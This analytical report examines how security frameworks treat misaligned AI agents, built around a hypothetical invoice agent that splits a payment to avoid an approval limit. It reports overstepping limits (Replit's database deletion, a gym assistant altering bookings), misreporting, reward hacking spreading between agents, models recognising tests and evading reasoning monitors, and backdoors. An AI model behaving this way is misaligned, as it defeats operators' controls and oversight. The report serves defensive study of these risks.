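The percentages are probably higher than a company would see in normal use, since an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In all such tests, the model may also recognise that the environment is simulated. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in the first scenario, the model had correctly written that it was in a simulation. Whether it would behave better in a real environment depends on whether it can tell the difference, which Mythos 5 failed to do.

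### Cases from ordinary business

Few companies run hacking exercises, so the table applies the three questions to four cases closer to the invoice agent, two documented and two hypothetical.

| Case | Status | Did anyone instruct the harm? | Did the agent have permission? | Did it have evidence the action was unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking, Australia | Documented, August 2026 | No | No approval from the user | Probably, if it saw the booking rules |
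| Replit database deletion | Documented, July 2025 | No | Access, but not approval | Yes |
| Deleted backups (OWASP) | Hypothetical | No | Yes | Not specified |
| Split invoice payment | Hypothetical | No | For each payment, but not for the total | Yes, if its instructions mentioned approval |

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relays an ABC News report about a user who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, which seems right because the assistant achieved what the user wanted in a way the user had not approved.

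ASD does not say whether the assistant had read the gym's rules or just found that the system accepted its requests. If it had never seen the rules, more of the fault lies with the gym's software. Even then, an assistant should probably be able to work out that a stranger on a waiting list doesn't want to be removed from it.

Jason Lemkin, a software investor testing Replit's coding agent, had explicitly told it to make no further changes without his approval. It deleted his production database anyway, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. The agent also had more access than it needed, since it did not have to be able to delete live data during a freeze. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which removes that access regardless of what the agent decides to do.

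OWASP gives a plausible example of an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, but does not present it as a real incident. The agent has permission to delete the backups and nobody has told it to keep them, so one could blame a badly written instruction. The opposing view is that any competent administrator would know to keep backups without being told.

The company running the agent could adapt Anthropic's method to settle such cases. It could show a fresh copy of the model the same files, without the goal of cutting costs, and ask whether the owner would want the backups deleted. If the answer is no, the agent had the knowledge it needed and didn't use it. If the answer is yes, the model lacks that knowledge, and the company should write better instructions or use a different model.

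### Configuration failure or a separate cause

Many security specialists see these incidents as ordinary containment failures. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Several details of the incidents support this view. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI had several weeks of warnings. Replit's repair was a permission change familiar to any database administrator.

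The other view is that a misconfiguration only made the harm possible, and that the agent's choices were a second cause. The misconfiguration doesn't explain why one agent exploits it and another reports it. A company that only fixes the flaw will be surprised again when the agent finds another way in, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory after the repairs of early July.

Both sides can cite the same incident report because a single incident involves only one configuration and one set of choices. Finding out whether the configuration or the choices caused the harm requires changing one while keeping the other fixed.

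Anthropic tested the effect of model choice by giving different models the same transcript. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. The misconfiguration was identical each time, so it can't explain the difference. The ranking was different at the point where the research model acted against its neighbours. There, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. These re-runs covered only one turn and started from another model's actions, so they are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of which model is safest.

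Other results come from keeping the same model and changing its setup. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Instructions are part of the setup and evidently have a large effect, but that effect fades over later turns, while the protection from a correctly configured firewall does not.

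According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it access. This incident did not involve a misconfigured network. The access could still be called too broad, but if that counts as a configuration failure, so does every case in which an agent was able to do something, and no incident could count against the view that configuration is to blame.

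The evidence therefore favours two causes, and a company can reduce either. Isolation would have been enough for the hacking test, where the agent didn't need the internet, but the invoice agent has to reach the bank to do its job. The company can narrow that access, for example with a rule on each invoice's total, but it has to think of each loophole before the agent finds it.

The manufacturer could run a small version of these experiments itself. Using the log of the €18,000 invoice, it would re-run the agent from just before the first €9,000 payment, in a copy of the system that can't move money. In some runs it would add an instruction that the approval limit applies to the whole invoice. If the agent then waits for the clerk, the original instructions were at fault. If it still splits the payment, the company should try another model, and if every model splits it, review how it set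 the task.

Security teams should be careful about taking an agent's own explanation as evidence. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model kept writing that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the same monitor flagged about half.

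## How frameworks treat misaligned agents

Few companies will run experiments like these before they deploy an agent. They are more likely to consult a framework. Frameworks' coverage of misaligned agents ranges from nothing to a detailed set of practices, and four questions help to grade it.

1. Does the framework name the threat, meaning harm that an agent causes without an attacker directing it?
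2. Does it give a threat model, stating what the agent could damage and what access and abilities to assume it has?
3. Does it recommend a control that matches this threat?
4. Does it describe a test that would show whether the control works against this threat?

For the invoice agent, a heading such as "Rogue Agents" would only name the threat. A threat model would add that the agent can make any number of payments of up to €10,000 each, and may look for ways to avoid late fees. A matching control would limit the total paid per invoice. To test it, the manufacturer could give a copy of the agent an €18,000 invoice that falls due while the clerk is away, and count how often the copy pays without approval.

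The table applies these questions to seven documents. For ATLAS, MAESTRO and Cisco, it uses the same versions as the earlier crosswalk.

| Framework | Threat named | Threat model | Matching control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | No | No | No | No |
| MAESTRO | Partly: goal misalignment that spreads between agents | Left to the analyst | Left to the analyst | No |
| Cisco | Partly: within its definition of AI safety | No: the objectives are attackers' | No | No |
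| OWASP's agent list | Yes: "Rogue Agents" | Partly: mixed with compromise | Yes: behaviour monitoring, isolation, kill switches | Partly: periodic checks of behaviour |
| Five Eyes guidance | Yes: goal misalignment, specification gaming, deception | Partly: describes the behaviour more than its limits | Yes | Partly: recommends adversarial testing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes: "SI control incident" | Yes | Yes | Partly: recommends red-teaming and drills |
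| NIST draft attack taxonomy | Outside its stated scope | – | – | – |

"Partly" in the last column means that the publisher recommends testing without giving a scenario, a measurement and an acceptable result. None of the seven frameworks gets a "Yes" there. ATLAS gets low grades because its purpose is to catalogue what adversaries do. Some of its mitigations would still limit a misaligned agent, but MITRE matched them to attacks. MAESTRO's grades are a little harsh, because an analyst could use its seven layers to work through all four questions for one system.

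### How "Rogue Agents" entered the OWASP list

In 2024 the security company Trend Micro compared its idea of "rogue AI" with existing frameworks. It observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. It preferred to ask whether a person or an AI system caused a harm, whether it was accidental or deliberate, and when it was caused.

OWASP's list for LLM applications had no entry for misalignment then, and the 2025 and 2026 editions have none either. The closest entries are excessive agency and misinformation, but neither covers an agent that uses the access it needs for its work to act against its operator's wishes.

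OWASP's first taxonomy for agents, from February 2025, separated misaligned agents from compromised ones. According to the summary in *Agent Security*, entry T7 was "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", while T13, "Rogue Agents", dealt with compromised agents. The top-ten list of December 2025 has no separate entry for misalignment. It keeps "Rogue Agents", in tenth place, which now has to cover both misaligned and compromised agents.

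OWASP's descriptions of the combined entry don't quite agree. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". But *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the code-security company Snyk, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised" agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. SecureFlag's *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* uses almost the same wording, so both companies probably took it from OWASP's own entry.

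Taken literally, that definition excludes the split payment. Nobody had compromised the invoice agent, and "malicious" is a poor description of an agent that was trying to save its owner a late fee. Other companies describe the entry differently. Aikido replaces "malicious" with "misaligned", and Zealynx says a rogue agent need not be malicious.

| Company | Cause of the behaviour | Examples or patterns |
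|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Malice or compromise | Reinterpreted objectives, pursuit of a proxy measure |
| SecureFlag | Malice or compromise | Steps that look normal individually but become harmful over time |
| Palo Alto Networks | Compromise or malice | Collusion, self-replication, hijacked workflows |
| Aikido | Compromise or misalignment | Silent approval of unsafe actions, deleted backups |
| Zealynx | Misalignment | Reward hacking, specification gaming |
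| PointGuard AI | A poisoned source or badly chosen metrics | Gamed metrics, data theft that continues after the source is gone |

The narrower wording seems to have come from OWASP, and two of the six companies explicitly mention misalignment, so it would be unfair to blame vendors for replacing misalignment with compromise. The cause a definition gives for an agent's misbehavior also matters less in practice than the table suggests. For example, Snyk's definition mentions only malice and compromise, but its lesson describes agents that follow every rule while defeating the purpose of their work.

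Zealynx gives the most useful examples for an ordinary business. A customer-support agent is judged by how many tickets it resolves, so it closes them after giving partial answers. A security agent is judged by how quickly it fixes problems, so it suppresses ambiguous findings that would slow it down. Both failures happen without an attacker and are caused by a measure the company chose.

The different definitions create a problem for buyers. One supplier may have tested for agents under an outsider's control and another for agents that cheat to meet their targets, yet both can honestly say they tested for "Rogue Agents".

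### Controls for behaviour that stays within permissions

Snyk gives the fullest account of controls for this entry. Its lesson follows Indexer, a fictional agent that maintains a company's internal search engine. Indexer reads an ordinary-looking memo that recommends wider coverage and describes popularity as a sign of value. Its permissions allow it to follow links outside its approved document stores, and it starts to do so. Other agents come to rely on the larger index. Indexer then ranks security advisories as irrelevant because few people open them. A compliance review misses a known vulnerability as a result, and investigators find that Indexer broke no rule.

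The scenario begins with a poisoned document, so even this account of misbehaviour starts with something close to an attack. But Snyk says the entry covers what an agent does after it starts to drift, whatever the cause, so the controls are useful for misaligned agents too.

The first control is a manifest, a machine-readable description of what the agent should do as well as what it can do. For the invoice agent, it might state that each invoice normally leads to one payment. The software that runs the agent would reject the second €9,000 payment, even though the agent had permission to make it. Companies already use manifests to describe agents' tools and identities. Snyk acknowledges that using them to describe intent is still emerging, and most teams have never written such a specification for any system.

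Other controls track patterns over time. A company can record which people and agents depend on an agent's output, so it knows what would break if it switched the agent off. It can regularly check that the agent still behaves as declared, which is different from checking its identity. For an agent like Indexer, it can test whether important documents remain easy to find. Snyk also recommends watchdog agents that monitor the others, but warns that watchdogs can drift too and should only be able to raise alerts.

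If these measures detect a problem, the company can cancel the agent's tasks, revoke its credentials and preserve its memory and recent actions for investigators. A person would have to approve its return. Aikido's shorter list for the same entry is strict governance, sandboxing, behaviour monitoring and kill switches.

Snyk compares rogue agents to Knight Capital's failure in 2012. After a faulty software update, the firm's trading system ran old code and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no attacker, and every trade was authorised. The failure is good evidence for limiting how much an automated system can do before somebody checks it. It is a weaker example of misalignment. Knight's program had no information suggesting that its owners didn't want the trades, so the failure was a bug under the three questions in the previous section.

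### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

ASD's ACSC and its partners deal with misalignment more directly than OWASP. Besides specification gaming, they warn that agents may push a goal to extremes where nobody has enforced a boundary, or misread a vague instruction. Agents may also be deceptive, misrepresenting their actions to avoid shutdown or concealing vulnerabilities they have found. They think agents may behave differently under evaluation partly because designers optimise them for important tests.

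The agencies don't collect their remedies in one place. The table brings together the recommendations most relevant to each problem.

| Problem | Recommendation | Who can best carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Reward modelling and adversarial testing, with security constraints alongside performance goals | Developer |
| Vague or unbounded goals | Narrow objectives with explicit prohibitions that the agent cannot override | Deploying company |
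| Goal drift | Compare the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts | Deploying company |
| Deception | Compare stated intentions with actions, and the agent's reports with independent logs | Deploying company |
| Different conduct under evaluation | Vary the timing, tools and presence of other agents | Developer |
| Evasion of safeguards | Regularly assess whether the agent can bypass monitors, filters and human approval | Developer or deploying company |

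Reward modelling means training a second model to score behaviour, then using the scores to train the agent. The manufacturer can't do this with a model it rents, but it can ask the supplier whether the scores reflected security as well as completed tasks. The agencies direct this advice mainly to developers and vendors, and suggest that operators refer to it when choosing an agent.

Some of these measures would miss the split payment. The invoice agent's objective was always to minimise late fees, so a comparison with the approved baseline would find no drift. The agent's stated intention might also match its action, if it wrote that it would pay in two instalments. An explicit rule against paying any invoice above €10,000 without approval would be more useful, provided software outside the model enforces it.

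The agencies' advice on incident response is narrower than their discussion of risks. They tell organisations to prepare procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". A security team that followed this literally would have a plan for stolen credentials but not for an agent that went wrong on its own. The agencies partly fill this gap by also recommending that organisations automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and keep earlier versions so that they can return to one that behaved well.

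The agencies acknowledge that existing evaluations can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They say these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They therefore recommend tests without being able to specify a good one, which is reasonable for guidance published in May 2026. As a result, a company can follow the guidance completely and still not know how its agent will behave.

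### "Uninstructed" actions and the October 2026 practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that focuses on misaligned behaviour, after models under test carried out break-ins that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test environments.

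The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. The policies can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the organisation.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. A footnote explains that the agencies count an action as instructed if a prompt injection or a backdoor in the model caused it, because the attacker gave the instruction. Hidden text that makes the invoice agent pay a fraudster therefore belongs to conventional incident response, while the split payment is a control incident if the company considers it significant. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

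Another footnote compares control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which NIST had already defined. A system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers. But an agent that moves a machine or contacts an outsider without permission may cause only a control incident.

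The definition of a control incident doesn't depend on what the agent knew. An investigator only has to show that the agent bypassed the approval step and that nobody told it to. Before calling the split payment misaligned, the investigator would have to find out whether the agent had evidence that a clerk's approval applied to the whole invoice. The control incident category is wider than misalignment and includes some honest mistakes. It is also easier to use, because a security team can start its response without settling a dispute about the agent's goals.

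Some cases remain difficult to classify. In the Indexer scenario, a planted memo changes how the agent understands its job, and months later the agent hides security advisories that the memo never mentioned. The attacker directed the general change but not the hiding of advisories. Requests between agents are easier to classify because the definition covers groups of agents and names only operators and adversaries as sources of instruction. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore not normally count as instructed just because a fellow agent requested it.

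The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the clerk happened to see both €9,000 payments in the queue and cancelled them, the company would have lost no money and probably wouldn't have recorded the event. Under this definition, it would have a reason to investigate.

The ten practices follow the usual order of incident management.

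| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, preserve and study the evidence. 6. Limit or stop what the agent is doing. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting the agent. |
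| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information with the public. |

Many of the technical controls under the first practice are familiar, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections. Others are specific to agents. Developers should discard infrastructure after one use where possible, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and give agents instructions that clearly state the task's limits. They should also build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly.

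Most of the threat model comes from one item, in which NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design security controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This replaces the usual assumption that gaps in software go unexploited until an attacker finds them. It gives engineers a standard to design for and is consistent with OpenAI's experience with Artifactory.

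The fourth practice addresses a weakness in current monitoring. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests. There is too much data for people to read. The agencies want both humans and AI systems to test the controls, with AI testers used only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. They also encourage outside audits and more executive involvement in decisions to pause or restart a project.

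The practices still don't provide the kind of test described in the fourth question. They include red-teaming, drills and severity criteria, but the agencies list severity scores and red-teaming for critical systems as areas for future work. Two laboratories could follow the guidance and still measure their agents in ways that can't be compared.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so some items are irrelevant to the manufacturer. For example, it does not need to look for channels through which an agent could copy model weights, because it never holds the weights. But it would benefit from clear task limits, a quick way to stop the agent and a record of near-misses.

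The definitions are beginning to reach companies that don't train models. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) repeats them for industrial security readers. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches the practices to what the company sells, which is inventory, anomaly detection and visibility for industrial systems. As with the OWASP lists, customers may learn about the new category through products built for an older one.

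### The NIST draft taxonomy

NIST's draft of 9 November 2026, by Hamin and co-authors, takes the older approach of sorting attacks partly by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An agent that splits an invoice to avoid a fee has no obvious place in this scheme.

This scope is defensible because the title describes a taxonomy of attacks, which can leave out accidents without being wrong. It would mislead only a company that treated it as a complete list of what can go wrong with an agent. That is a real possibility because the draft is meant to inform other standards and practice guides for "assessing and managing the security of SI systems". Any that take all their categories from it will also leave out accidents.

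NIST accepts comments until 18 December. A short passage could refer readers to the definition of a control incident, where NIST deals with misalignment. This would reduce the risk without changing the taxonomy or requiring NIST to decide whether misalignment is a security problem.

NIST has already widened its scope in other work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting that drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. The report covers harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, which security teams use in many industries. If the update includes uninstructed actions, many companies will read about them in a guide they already follow.

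### Insider-risk programmes

Security specialists often compare rogue agents to insiders. Palo Alto Networks calls them "autonomous insider threats", and Sotiropoulos has used the same phrase. The comparison is natural because an agent has legitimate access and its actions look normal. ASD's ACSC and its partners also make the comparison, but for an agent that a malicious actor has compromised.

Pistillo and colleagues take the comparison further in their June 2026 paper, arguing that misaligned AI is a new kind of insider risk. But existing insider-risk programmes define an insider as a person, so a programme that covers unintentional harm and monitors the systems the invoice agent uses may still have no authority to investigate the agent. The programme does cover the agent's human supervisor, who may have done nothing wrong.

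This matters most when a company decides who should respond. In the split payment, the security team would find no intrusion and the finance team would find two valid payments. The insider-risk team has experience with authorised users who bypass procedures, but it could reasonably close the case if its definition of an insider covers only persons. Extending the definition to AI agents would make that team responsible for responding.

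Some methods used with employees would transfer well to agents. Separation of duties stops any single actor, whether an employee or a program, from completing a sensitive task alone. Reviews after a suspicious pattern of payments would also work. Methods that depend on human circumstances, such as looking for debts, grievances or a sudden resignation, would not work because, as Snyk notes, an agent offers no such cues.

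A company can also suspend an agent without a hearing, read a complete record of its actions, and run a copy through the same situation again, none of which it can do with an employee. These options are a reason to involve the engineers who run the agent, rather than rely only on a programme designed for people. But the engineers chose the agent's goals and permissions, so if they handled such cases alone, they would be investigating their own work. A joint review seems better, with engineers replaying the events and insider-risk staff judging whether the agent got around a control that mattered.

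### Whether containment works regardless of cause

The best defence of the attack-centred frameworks is that they may not need a separate entry for misalignment. Least privilege limits what an agent can do, and logging shows what it did. If an invoice agent can't reach the payroll system, it can't damage payroll, whether the threat is a fraudster, a software bug or an unwanted goal.

Limits enforced by software outside the model work the same way whether improper payments result from fraud or misalignment. Suppose the bank accepts no more than €30,000 a day from the agent, and somebody reviews the payments every five working days. Improper payments between two reviews can't exceed 5 × €30,000 = €150,000, whatever caused them. A limit of €10,000 per payment sets no such ceiling, because the agent can make any number of payments. A framework that recommended the daily limit to guard against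 fraud would therefore also limit losses from misalignment, even if it didn't mention misalignment.

Like a misaligned agent, a skilled attacker who controls an agent might alter records, deceive a clerk or search for misconfigurations. A company that prepares for an attacker with the agent's full access has therefore prepared for much of what a misaligned agent could do. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend several controls that work against both, such as denying agents write access to their logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

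Other controls depend on assumptions about the agent's conduct.

| Control | Assumption | How to reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The record is complete and accurate | Record actions in the tools and the bank, not only in the agent's own reports |
| Human approval | The agent describes the action fairly | Show the clerk the original invoice and purchase order |
| Stop when uncertain | The agent recognises and reports uncertainty | Set fixed conditions that stop it |
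| Testing before launch | The agent behaves the same way in use | Keep checking after launch |
| Shutdown | The agent doesn't have to cooperate | Revoke its access from outside |

Logging needs the most qualification, because a log limits harm only if somebody reads it in time and recognises the problem. The same agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that tools may act outside what the monitoring system covers. In the example above, the log doesn't stop any payments and reduces the loss only by shortening the time until the next review. If the reviewer considers two payments of €9,000 to a genuine supplier normal, the log doesn't reduce the loss at all.

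Least privilege has a different limit. Snyk stresses that rogue agents need no extra permissions to do harm. The invoice agent needs permission to pay invoices, and the rules that narrow this permission depend on which threats the company considered. A team that considers only fraudsters will confirm account numbers but may overlook a payment that is correct except that nobody approved the total.

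The cause also affects what the company should do afterwards. After a prompt injection, it can remove the malicious invoice, check for others and correct any false notes. A misaligned agent may do the same thing again with clean inputs, so the company has to change the agent's instructions, model or access. Restoring a backup and changing passwords would not fix the problem. NIST, NSA and CISA reflect this in their seventh practice, under which a company restarts an agent only after verifying and strengthening its containment.

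Testing for misalignment also has to differ from testing for fraud. A red team playing the fraudster sends the agent false invoices and sees what it pays. To find misalignment, testers have to give the agent honest work with an obstacle, such as an absent clerk and a deadline, and see whether it waits. There is no reason for an attack catalogue to include this test, and the manufacturer could not learn the result from any of the controls the catalogue recommends.

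## Other threats the frameworks treat thinly

A company that ran the test with the absent clerk would learn how one agent behaves alone, in a situation it may recognise as a test. The agent might behave differently alongside other agents or in real use. Its model might have learned behaviour in training that the test doesn't trigger. The agent might also harm a supplier, whose losses the manufacturer isn't measuring.

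The table grades three frameworks on these threats, using the same version of ATLAS as before. "Named only" means a framework mentions the threat or addresses a narrower version of it. "Covered" means it also recommends a control aimed at the threat, which is a lower standard than the four questions in the previous section.

| Threat | ATLAS | OWASP's agent list | Five Eyes guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
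| Misbehaviour that spreads among uncompromised agents | Absent | Named only: cascading failures | Named only: structural risks |
| Different behaviour under test | Absent | Named only: concealment | Covered |
| A model or dataset that an outsider has tampered with | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hidden behaviour from the supplier or the training process | Absent | Absent | Named only: flawed training goals |
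| Harm to outsiders | Named only: harm caused by an adversary | Named only: spread to other customers | Not among its five risk groups |

All three frameworks cover tampering by outsiders, so it is not a blind spot and the discussion below drops it.

### Misbehaviour that spreads between agents

Cheating can spread among agents without an attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design and analysis fixed in advance, involving about 20,000 agents. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test required.

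Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheating code pass an automated check also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating could also start without a planted cheater. In one experiment, 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who had an empty record and didn't read the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

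Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

The 94% comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and is not a general rate for AI agents. A single accepted cheat raised cheating to 58% in a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. The habit also faded when a fresh agent took over. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, but only 39%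 of fresh agents working from those agents' notes did, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Suppose the manufacturer runs ten invoice agents that share a payment log. One agent splits an invoice, the bank accepts both halves, and the log marks them "paid". If Vaid's result carries over to payments, which nobody has tested, the other nine could learn from the log to split invoices too. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The equivalent for payments would be to mark one as accepted only after checking the invoice's total.

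*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian AI Safety Institute in August, describes several other ways groups of agents fail. One is the cascading failure, which OWASP also lists. Another is false consensus, in which agents agree on a wrong answer because they share a model or defer to one another. The report cites a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A vote among three agents is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

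"Shared-understanding drift" differs from both because it needs no initial error. Agents keep adapting to one another until their common terms and records no longer match the facts or the task, even though each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has. The report's own example is a mixed case, since it did begin with an error. In a public experiment called AI Village, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the failure.

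Frameworks usually describe cascading failures as starting with something broken. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a lesson on OWASP's entry, gives four possible starting points: a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory entry, a malicious prompt and a corrupted tool response. The first needs no attacker, so the entry covers more than attacks. But Vaid's agents saw that a forbidden method had worked and used it themselves, without passing a faulty result down a chain. A circuit breaker that isolates failing agents would not have isolated them, because their work was recorded as accepted.

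As Snyk defines it, OWASP's "Rogue Agents" entry covers only malicious or compromised agents, so it doesn't fill the gap either. The Five Eyes agencies advise changing which other agents are present during a test. That advice is meant for a different problem, but it could also reveal the effect Vaid found. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come closer, since their definition of a control incident includes groups of agents that nobody instructed.

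The Australian report, itself a framework, covers this threat better than the others. It recommends checking a system's final output against the original task, recording where shared files came from, and testing agents together while deliberately introducing faults. It acknowledges that such tests are expensive and that no standard method exists. Reid and colleagues classify both the Five Eyes guidance and OWASP's agent list as guidance for single agents. This slightly understates OWASP's list, which has entries for communication between agents and for cascading failures.

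Most companies could reasonably leave this threat to model developers for now. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted seldom connect agents to one another on purpose, and Claude Opus 5.5's track record suggests that training can prevent much of the copying. But developers can't control what a customer's payment log marks as accepted. Frameworks could at least include a warning to companies about shared records before connected agents become common.

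### Agents that recognise a test

A test before launch is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it will at work. Suppose the invoice agent splits 10% of large invoices when it thinks the work is real, and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the testers will see it split 10% × 10% = 1% of large invoices. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

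*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states that current models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour. It adds that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from one that its developer had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a test gives good and bad models the same result, it can't be used to choose between them.

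A test result can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Some of Anthropic's models did serious harm in simulated incidents after correctly noting that nothing was real. A company therefore can't correct its test results by assuming that the real rate is always worse.

Reid and colleagues identify a related limit in testing other companies' agents. One demonstration proves that an agent has an ability, but no number of tests can prove that it lacks one it has reason to hide. The same applies to a company's own agent if the agent behaves better when it detects a test.

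The Five Eyes agencies address the risk that an agent recognises a test by recommending that testers vary the timing, the tools and the other agents present. This makes a test harder to recognise but doesn't show whether the agent recognised it. OWASP names concealment, and its periodic behaviour checks would help because they continue after launch. ATLAS has no category for the problem unless an adversary causes it.

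The manufacturer could check its test by comparing the results with real use. If the agent splits none of 500 large invoices in testing but six of the first 500 after launch, the test failed to reveal the agent's fault. Somebody would have to look for split payments in real use to make this comparison, and it would come too late to prevent the first ones. A payment limit would have to contain the loss in the meantime.

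Developers are better equipped than their customers to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. They can read the model's full reasoning, examine its internal activity and compare versions from different stages of training, while a company that rents the model may see only its answers and actions. Frameworks can reasonably leave detection methods to developers, but they should still describe the problem, because a security team that doesn't know about it will trust a clean test result too much.

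### Harm that begins with the supplier or in training

Supply-chain categories such as OWASP's mostly cover tampering on the way to the customer. But a model can be harmful even if it arrives exactly as its supplier made it.

A supplier could deliberately train a model to favour its own interests, or those of a government, without telling customers. An employee could do the same without telling the supplier. The harm can also be accidental, as when OpenAI's training process rewarded an agent for stealing a software library it was supposed to recreate. In all these cases, a digital signature would still confirm that the customer had received the file the supplier released, because nobody altered it afterwards.

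Ordinary testing is unlikely to find behaviour that occurs only in response to a specific trigger. Suppose the invoice agent's model approves any invoice containing a particular phrase, which occurs by chance in one invoice in 100,000. A tester who tries 1,000 ordinary invoices has about a 1% chance of trying one that contains the phrase. If the supplier chose a random string of characters instead, the chance would be practically zero.

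*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by which part of an agent system they concern and how soon the threat takes effect. The slowest threats include harmful behaviour stored in a model's weights or training data. When Chu extended the search by a year, to April 2026, the number of papers on the slowest threats to the underlying model rose from two to six. One new paper tested eight kinds of backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger activates). Another demonstrated attacks on individual neurons whose effects persisted after training with human feedback, a common method of making models safer.

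Chu found no published defence against this slowest class of threat in the wider ecosystem of suppliers, tools and plugins. One person did the sorting and only 18 of the papers were mainly about defences, so a gap may mean only that the survey missed something. Chu also concludes that no benchmark in the survey measures such threats, which is hard to reconcile with the paper that tested eight kinds of backdoor. Chu may mean benchmarks for complete agents, not for models alone. Experiments with backdoors don't show that any supplier has sold a model containing one.

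AI agents now help develop new models, which gives flaws another way into the supply chain. Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent corrupts its successor's training data or scoring, and the successor then does the same to the next model. They label their diagram of the cycle "illustrative". Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A flaw could therefore get past the human reviewers, though these figures don't show that one has.

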